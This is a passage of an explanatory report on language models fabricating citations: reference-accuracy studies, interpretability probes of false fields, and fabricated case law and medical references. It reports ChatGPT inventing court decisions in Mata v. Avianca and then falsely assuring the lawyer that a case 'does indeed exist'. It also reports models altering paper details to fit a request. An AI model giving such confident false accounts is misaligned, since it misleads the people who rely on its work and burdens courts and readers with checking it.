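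The main title comes from the 2014 paper and the magazine from the 2020 article. Niimi attributes the subtitle to the many surveys of the field. A much-cited 2013 review, "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", is a closer match, and its first author, Yoshua Bengio, is the last author in GPT-4.1's list. Niimi scored the reference as a faulty version of the 2020 article, but a reader could equally call it a non-existent work by real authors.

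Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, an early kind of neural network that stores patterns and retrieves the closest match when given part of one. When two stored patterns are very similar, the network can retrieve a blend it never stored. Other researchers have shown that attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, can be written in the same mathematical form. Niimi presents the comparison only as an analogy, and the mathematical result does not show that a model stores bibliographic records this way.

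*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of interference. A model has to store many more facts than it has separate directions in its internal space, so the facts overlap, and recalling one brings in noise from the others. Frequent repetition in training strengthens a fact's signal, and larger models have less noise. This would explain why references to obscure papers go wrong first. The study's measurements fit this account, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

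### Other models and other requests

Niimi's citation figures come from one model and would probably change with model size. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. A larger model may therefore correctly cite papers that are too obscure for a smaller one.

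From 16 of the models, the researchers derived a formula for the quality of a reference, which combines its accuracy with its relevance to the topic:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(5.19 − 1.48 × log₁₀ P − 0.46 × log₁₀ S))

S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and the coefficients make sense if P is the number of parameters in billions. If so, a 405-billion-parameter model scores about 0.81 on climate change, which has 1.2 million works, but 0.35 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. An 8-billion-parameter model scores 0.26 and 0.04 on the same topics. The formula explains 60% of the variation. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the co-authors tested it separately and found that it agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time.

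The smallest models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

The preference for famous work also appears in a much larger sample. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o suggest about 275,000 references for 10,000 papers. Of those that matched a real work, about 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. References with no match tended to be more recent.

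Recent papers have had less time to gather citations, and some appeared after a model's training data ended. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a test of ten models in which 74.1% of references had no match when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work. Both figures are well above the study's overall rate of about 42%, so they can't describe the full set of references, and the gap between them is more informative than either number. The gap also suggests that Niimi's request for recent papers made GPT-4.1 look worse than a request for classic ones would have.

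A request can also push a model to change details of a paper that it could otherwise recall. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for journal articles on topics where most of the important papers appear at conferences. In one reference, a model moved "Autoformer", a well-known NeurIPS paper, to an IEEE journal and invented a volume, issue and page range. GPT-5.2 turned conference papers into journal articles in 2.8% of its references with reasoning switched off and in 9.2% with it on, when the model works through intermediate steps before answering. Gemini's rate rose from 4.4% with minimal reasoning to 10.0% with more.

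Reasoning seems to help when the request is easier to satisfy. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) tested the model without search between July and September 2026, asking it for 20 references relevant to each of 1,000 papers. A checking program matched 78.3% of the references to real works at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. The program required a close match on the title and the first author's surname but only 50% similarity across the full author list, so a reference with several wrong co-authors could still pass.

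## Signals inside the model when a field is wrong

Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect the numbers it computes as it processes a reference. Chen and colleagues first measured how often each field was wrong, then used these numbers to compare errors in different fields.

### Accuracy by field in nine open models

The nine models wrote references on 50 computer science topics, in lists of 5, 10 and 15 and in eight citation styles, such as APA and IEEE. A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, and GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for those that did not fully match. Two experts checked a sample of 200 verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in lists of 15.

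| Model | Title | Authors | Venue | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 29.1 | 7.1 | 23.0 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.2 | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32.5 | 10.3 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 34.4 | 9.1 | 25.9 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 31.2 | 6.2 | 20.4 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
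| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 34.1 | 8.2 | 25.5 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 22.5 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 10.9 | 3.4 | 12.5 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8 | 13.3 | 29.2 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

Author lists were the weakest field for every model at every list length. These models are much smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, so the percentages don't show how current commercial products perform.

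Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got more DOIs right than titles, which Chen and colleagues attribute to memorised identifiers. The checking method may also have contributed. If a reference had a DOI, the program looked it up in OpenAlex and compared the reference with the record it found. A DOI from another paper could therefore count as correct while the title and authors beside it counted as wrong, unless the web search revealed the mismatch.

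Citation style made no measurable difference. Author lists were wrong 86% to 89% of the time in every style, and no field's error rate varied by as much as four percentage points. But this was a weak test of whether style matters, because the models had to return each reference as five labelled fields whatever the style and never wrote out a complete APA or IEEE entry.

The three DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning DeepSeek trained existing smaller models on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. The 14B version did far worse than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on every field. The 32B version was slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on authors in lists of 15, and in lists of five it led on authors (19.8% to 16.0%) and years (47.5% to 43.0%), although Chen and colleagues write that it trails on every field. It was far behind only on DOIs, where the scoring is doubtful. These results concern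 a training method, so they don't conflict with GPT-5.5 producing better references at higher reasoning effort.

### Authors and years compared with Niimi's results

The low author scores here are consistent with Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 often got the first author right, even for papers with modest citation counts. Chen and colleagues scored the author list as one field, while Niimi scored the first author and the co-authors separately. For example, GPT-4.1's reference to the Mega paper has the right first author and four wrong co-authors, so the first author is correct by Niimi's method but the full list is incorrect. GPT-4.1 also did badly on co-authors, so the two studies agree about full lists.

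The studies measured different things about years. Niimi tested whether accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, while Chen and colleagues counted how often the year was right. A model that got the year right for 40% of both obscure and famous papers would have an accuracy of 40% and zero correlation between accuracy and citation count.

Niimi's correlation probably understates the effect of fame because it covers only the 68 partly wrong references and leaves out the 15 perfect ones, which all had correct years and tended to be well-known papers. Chen and colleagues' prompt, unlike Niimi's, put the title before the year, which gives a model more information to use when it generates the year. Even so, 40% accuracy doesn't prove that a model has memorised the years of individual papers, because neither study measured how often a guess based on the topic alone would be right.

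### A separate probe for each field

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(field is wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the model. If the probe can separate correct fields from incorrect ones, the hidden states contain information related to the error.

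Chen and colleagues built probes for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. They fed finished references back into the model with a tag around each field, then trained a separate probe on the tokens of each field, such as the title or author. They tested the probes on references from topics not used in training.

Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong field as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the fields they were trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields, so a probe trained to detect false titles was nearly useless on author lists.

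This is a problem for any single signal meant to detect fake references. A detector developed on invented titles could easily miss a real title with the wrong authors, a common error in these models. A separate score for each of the five fields would be safer and would show a reader which field to check. The separation between fields varies by model, however. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, probes transferred noticeably better from one field to another.

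A single detector trained on every kind of error at once could still work despite poor transfer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on names, dates and citations together, and some of their prompts asked for references. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct items, the adjusted version caught 72% of the false ones.

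Obeso and colleagues warn that their method is less suited to false relationships between real things. This is a serious weakness for recombined references, because a real title and real authors may each look genuine even when they don't belong together.

It is also unclear how much any of these probes reveals about what a model has memorised. Chen and colleagues' probes read a field after the model has written it, so they don't show that a warning signal existed before the mistake. They may also respond to patterns in the text, such as a list of very common surnames. The year probe worked best at layer 2, before the model had done much processing, so it may mainly have learned which years are usually wrong.

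Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested for this problem by comparing probes with classifiers given only the question and its labels, such as subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own questions, the hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about three percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B on two standard trivia collections, they added 21 to 25 points. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison, so some of their probes' success may come from the wording of the references.

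### Turning neurons up and down

To find out whether particular neurons cause the errors, Chen and colleagues first scored each neuron's contribution to its layer. They used a measure called CETT, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had used to find neurons associated with wrong answers to factual questions:

CETT = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

In this formula, a is the neuron's activation, w is the vector of its output weights, and y is the layer's whole output vector. The double bars mean a vector's length. A neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1. If the layer's output has length 20, the neuron's score is 0.05.

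Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has 1,769,472 of these neurons. For each field, Chen and colleagues averaged every neuron's score over the field's tokens and fitted a regression that predicts errors from the averages, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. They repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data. They kept the neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and scored higher when the field was wrong. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, and none when they shuffled the labels.

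They then multiplied the activations of the chosen neurons by a fixed number while the model wrote new references. Multiplying by 0 switches a neuron off, and multiplying by 4 amplifies it. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons. Each row of the table shows the accuracy of the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field | Neurons | Unchanged model | Switched off | Amplified ×4 | Random neurons off |
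|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching off the chosen neurons improved titles and authors by about six percentage points each, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. Each condition covered about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, each gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

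The comparison with random neurons gave p = 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Chen and colleagues compared the five fields, but treated venue as a tie and dropped it. With the four remaining pairs, the lowest p-value this test can give is 1/16, or 0.0625, however large the effect. The comparison also overstates the effect of the chosen neurons. They beat the random ones by 22.9 points on titles, but 16.4 of those points come from the damage done by switching off random neurons.

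Amplifying the neurons gives stronger evidence that they matter, because accuracy fell in all five fields. But amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a specific increase in false titles. Amplifying the DOI neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same figure Chen and colleagues got by switching off the author neurons. These results make it hard to call the neurons field-specific.

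An independent test by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, raises similar doubts about the original method. It confirmed on two Gemma models that a few neurons can predict wrong answers. But in Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 chosen neurons closely tracked neurons the method had not selected. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Repeated sampling, which Chen and colleagues used, makes the selection more stable, but a neuron that is selected consistently can still have close substitutes.

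All the neuron results come from one model and one academic discipline. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that neuron-based detectors averaged an AUC of 0.783 on the type of task they were trained on and 0.563 on other types. The six types varied widely, from trivia to legal questions and faulty code. The method can do better between more similar subjects. A detector that Cavus and colleagues trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions. Neurons found with computer science references might therefore work for medical ones, but that would need testing.

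### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Gao and colleagues found that amplifying the neurons they had identified made models more likely to accept false premises and to drop correct answers when a user objected. They concluded that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with the user. Some false references may therefore start when a model complies with a request for a reference rather than declining it.

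Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied that decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another, then checked the results by changing features in the original model.

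In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin, and when the researchers asked which sport he plays, these features stayed active and the model apologised. Michael Jordan's name activated "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

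The same mechanism can produce a false citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

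The "known" features respond to a familiar name, even when the model can't recall what the person wrote. Once the model starts answering, it fills in a plausible title. In Karpathy's case it gave the title of a real paper that he didn't write, but it could also have invented one. If this mechanism is common, well-known researchers should be wrongly credited more often than obscure ones, although Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

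Their account is only partial. They had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They suspect that familiar topics suppress the "can't answer" features as familiar names do. This would matter for the many requests for papers on a subject, but the Karpathy example does not test it.

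Later work on open models also suggests that signals against answering can be present but too weak. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. On average, the models still favoured an answer for 27% of them. The parts of each model that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the outcome. Amplifying the abstaining parts, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers. A small classifier that used the activity of both groups improved the rate of correct choices by 12.2 percentage points. Requests for references differ from these questions because suitable papers usually exist and the model may recall some of them.

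Kazei tried to steer the choice by shifting the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B just before it began its answer. A shift in one direction made nearly all its false answers open like refusals, but only about a third continued as real refusals. The opposite shift turned most refusals into false answers and left the originally correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how an answer begins, not what the model can recall. Such steering might stop a model from offering a false reference, but it would not help the model find the right one.

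## Fabricated case citations in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger sued Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee. The airline replied that he had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. The passenger's lawyers needed decisions showing that a bankruptcy could pause the deadline. In early 2023 one of them, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT, at first only for an argument, and the answer cited no cases. When he then told the chatbot to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", it "complied by making them up", Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in his June 2023 opinion.

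The resulting brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to produce them, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, so he could examine the text of the invented decisions as well as their citations.

### The invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. It named three real judges, but one, Patrick Higginbotham, sits on the Fifth Circuit. Its docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The text starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and then turns to Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Judge Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

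*Miller v. United Airlines* described a real event, the 1991 crash of United Airlines Flight 585. But it applied a treaty on international air travel to a domestic flight, and it dated United's bankruptcy to 1992, ten years too early. One of the airline's lawyers had the same name as former US Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales.

The fabricated case *Petersen v. Iran Air* has three identifiers, and each leads to a different real case. The docket number belongs to *Cummins-Allison Corp. v. Kappos*, the reporter page to *United States v. ISS Marine Services* and the Lexis database number to *United States v. Baker*, a Michigan case. The text of the fabricated opinion confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites *Petersen* itself as a precedent.

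The *Varghese* text cites six more decisions that do not exist as cited. The table lists them after the three federal decisions that Castel examined.

| Invented citation | What stands at that location |
|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* (D.C. Cir. 2019), from page 1291 |
| *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* (3d Cir. 1999), from page 352 |
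| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* (D.D.C. 2012), from page 121 |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984), from page 1153 |
| *Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley* (4th Cir. 1977), from page 709 |
| *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief Eleventh Circuit orders in other cases |
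| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean Offshore Deepwater Drilling*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* (11th Cir. 2014), from page 1269 |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* (11th Cir. 2008), from page 1235 |
| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th LLC* (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005), from page 455 |

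Castel gives the year of the real decision in eight of the nine rows, and ChatGPT's year matches in all eight. Reporter volumes come out in chronological order, so the volume number largely determines the year. The courts match less often, but four of the five Eleventh Circuit citations lead to Eleventh Circuit rulings. Thirteen appeals courts share the *Federal Reporter*, so random page numbers would rarely match the court this often. The model may have learned these volume and page numbers from real citations.

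Two of the case names are also real. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996 (volume 516 of the *United States Reports*), and the Second Circuit decided *In re BDC 56 LLC* in 2003 (volume 330 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series). ChatGPT kept both volume numbers but changed the reporters and gave years that fit the altered citations. A model that writes each field to fit the text before it could easily make this mistake.

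Other citations in *Varghese* were correct in every field but irrelevant. *In re Rimstat*, for example, concerns sanctions for misconduct by lawyers, not pausing a deadline during bankruptcy.

The two mismatches from Liu and colleagues described earlier, 995 F.2d 348 and 2019 WL 1396975, also pair a case name with another case's location. The first uses the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, which many real cases share, so a search by name alone would not have exposed the mismatch.

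Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and could not find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the reply that it "does indeed exist". Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel said the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

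### What the models of 2023 knew about case law

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested whether such errors were typical of the time. They sampled 5,000 real cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, then put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

The queries covered 14 tasks. The easiest were to say whether a case existed, which court decided it, where to find it and who wrote the opinion. Harder tasks were to give the outcome, a quotation, a precedent the opinion cited or the year a later decision overruled the case. The hardest were to say whether two cases agreed, or to give a case's facts, procedural stage, later history, main legal question or central holding.

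For nine tasks, the researchers compared the answers with existing records. The other five had no ready answer key, so they asked each question twice and counted an error when the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses errors that a model repeats in both answers, so the error rates for those tasks are minimums.

On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because every case in the main test was real and they tended to answer yes regardless. This tendency explains why ChatGPT's assurance about *Varghese* was not evidence that the case was real.

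All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Among the appeals courts, they did well on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and the Second, which includes New York, and worst on the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit result surprised the researchers because lawyers consider that court very influential.

Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the citation network. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply for cases above the 90th percentile. Errors were also more common for the oldest and newest cases than for those from the 1950s and 1960s. The drop in errors for central cases resembles Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 reproduces much-cited papers more accurately than obscure ones.

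Only one of the tasks behind the 58% figure asked for a case's citation, so the figure is not a rate of fabricated citations. The researchers also chose the cases at random, whereas a model drafting a brief can pick the cases it remembers best.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT on the same prompts

Liu and colleagues measured how often drafted documents contain false citations. They collected court filings with AI fabrications and reconstructed 92 prompts that could have produced them. One is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees, and it includes her income, debts and legal claims.

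They gave the prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each was the default for free users when it was current. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them in CourtListener and Westlaw for invented cases and mismatched names.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from August 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. In a statistical test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was about one in a thousand. That probably overstates the certainty a little, because the comparison starts from the lowest of eight rates, but the result is still good evidence that newer models did not keep improving over this period.

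The rates may not apply to ordinary legal drafting, because every prompt came from a filing in which AI had already made errors. They also exclude citations to real cases that do not support the argument, so the share of unusable citations was probably higher. The newest model tested is now a year old.

### Why a low error rate still means a lot of checking

A reader can't tell in advance which citations are false, so someone has to look up all of them. If each citation is equally likely to be false, and one error does not make another more likely, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one false one is:

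P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Here *r* is the model's error rate.

| Model | False citations | Lookups per false citation found | Chance of at least one in 10 citations | Chance of at least one in 20 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 4 | 94% | over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 81 | 12% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 15 | 49% | 74% |

In practice, false citations probably cluster in some documents, which would lower these chances somewhat. But the table shows that a longer list of citations can cancel out a lower error rate. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document. Human lawyers cite even more. Most of the federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021 that the researchers collected had up to 200 citations, and the longest had over 1,000.

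The newer models also cite less famous cases. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had themselves been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105 citations. A more obscure precedent may suit the argument better, but a judge is less likely to recognise it and a free database is less likely to include it.

Of 27,949 distinct citations in the older briefs, 2,854 (about 10%) were not in CourtListener. If 1,000 AI-generated citations included 12 false ones, and CourtListener lacked the same share of the genuine ones, a lookup would fail for about 100 genuine citations as well as for the false ones. At most one failure in nine would be a fabrication, so a person would have to investigate each failure by other means.

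### How many filings courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 filings, but their count includes Charlotin's data, so the two totals overlap.

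The latest figures suggest that the number of affected filings is falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the number as growing steadily.

Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The 2026 figures total 1,390. If they go by decision date, 944 cases are from earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin has probably added about 250 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. Courts can also take most of a year to rule on a faulty brief, so a fall in decisions is weak evidence about filings in the past few months.

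Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers only part of the problem. It includes cases where a court has found or implied that someone relied on fabricated material, and leaves out most allegations. It also misses false citations that nobody noticed or that the judge ignored. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. For the UK, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

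The count also covers cases rather than citations, so *Mata* counts once, although its entry lists ten fabricated authorities. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That may be true as a share of all litigation, but a count of detected cases can't show how many others courts have missed.

### Sanctions in 2026

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. It cited real cases, but the quotations were fabricated. Five days later, the defendants reported "fictitious citations, fabricated quotations, and hallucinated legal propositions", according to the court's order.

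*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer then admitted using an AI tool without checking the citations and filed a corrected brief. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal, though looking up the citations would not have exposed the brief's errors. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

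Courts have also had to decide who is responsible when several lawyers sign a brief. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings for Lexos Media in its case against Overstock had broken the federal rule on checking legal claims. The filings contained fabricated and misrepresented authorities. The court released one of the five from further sanctions.

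A federal magistrate judge in Delaware made a similar distinction in a case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Three lawyers had broken professional rules, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

### Who files these documents and who checks them

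Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Liu and colleagues found that the share involving unrepresented people has risen every year. These litigants have the most to gain from cheap drafting help, but they rarely have access to commercial databases and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

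Lawyers have fewer excuses, though some tell courts they had no time to check. Government lawyers have made the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case, which apparently came from an AI answer during an internet search. Brinsa describes a US federal prosecutor who filed invented quotations and then told the court he had submitted a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

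When the filer does not check the citations, the opposing lawyers, the judge and the judge's clerks have to. Checking takes time and money. Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 for a search and that the federal courts' own system charges by the page. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that one US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The other side still has to check whether the filer complied.

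Sanctions do not always repay the people who expose fabricated citations. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers exposed the false cases but did not ask for their fees, and the $5,000 penalty went to the court. The $2,500 fine in *Leiske* also went to the court, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

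## Fabricated references in medicine

On 12 April 2023, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write 30 short medical papers for their study, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023). They requested one paper for each combination of ten fields of medicine and three themes: prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities. For each paper, they asked for at least three references with PubMed IDs.

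ChatGPT produced 115 references, and two researchers independently searched for each one in three databases. They could not find 54 of them (47%). Another 53 (46%) cited a real work with at least one wrong detail, and only 8 (7%) were correct. In one paper, ChatGPT invented two references, one to Chen and one to Kwon. A third, to Telfer, had the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, pages and PubMed ID.

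The PubMed ID was wrong in all 107 faulty references, which were 93% of the total. In some references to real works, it may have been the only error, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that their results might have been better if they had not asked for the IDs.

In *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2023) also used ChatGPT-3.5, asking it for recent references and links on 12 topics in kidney medicine. It returned 610 references. The researchers classed 192 (31%) as fabricated and 40 (7%) as incomplete. The remaining 378 existed, but only 122 were correct in all six fields checked. The other 256 all had a wrong link.

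Suppadungsuk and colleagues say they classed a reference as fabricated only if every element was false. Under that rule, an invented title in a real journal would count as an existing reference with errors. But they found wrong titles in just 0.3% of the existing references, or about one in 378, so they must have put nearly all the invented titles in other categories. The 31% of references they called fabricated therefore probably includes recombined ones.

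### ChatGPT-5 and orthopaedic guidelines

Three years later, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test. The researchers turned 70 recommendations from four orthopaedic guidelines into questions. In February and March 2026, five medical students each put all 70 questions to the chatbot and checked the references in the answers they received against PubMed.

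Of the 2,736 references, 195 (7.13%) were fabricated and 1,350 (49.34%) were correct in all seven fields. The PubMed ID was wrong in 37.28% of the references, the title in 30.70%, the page range in 27.49% and the year in 7.24%.

The table compares these results with the two 2023 studies and with Linardon and colleagues' test of GPT-4o.

| Study | Model | References | Fabricated | Real work, wrong details | Fully correct |
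|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5, 2023 | 115 | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| Suppadungsuk and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5, 2023 | 610 | 31% | 42% | 20% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | 176 | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, 2026 | 2,736 | 7% | 44% | 49% |

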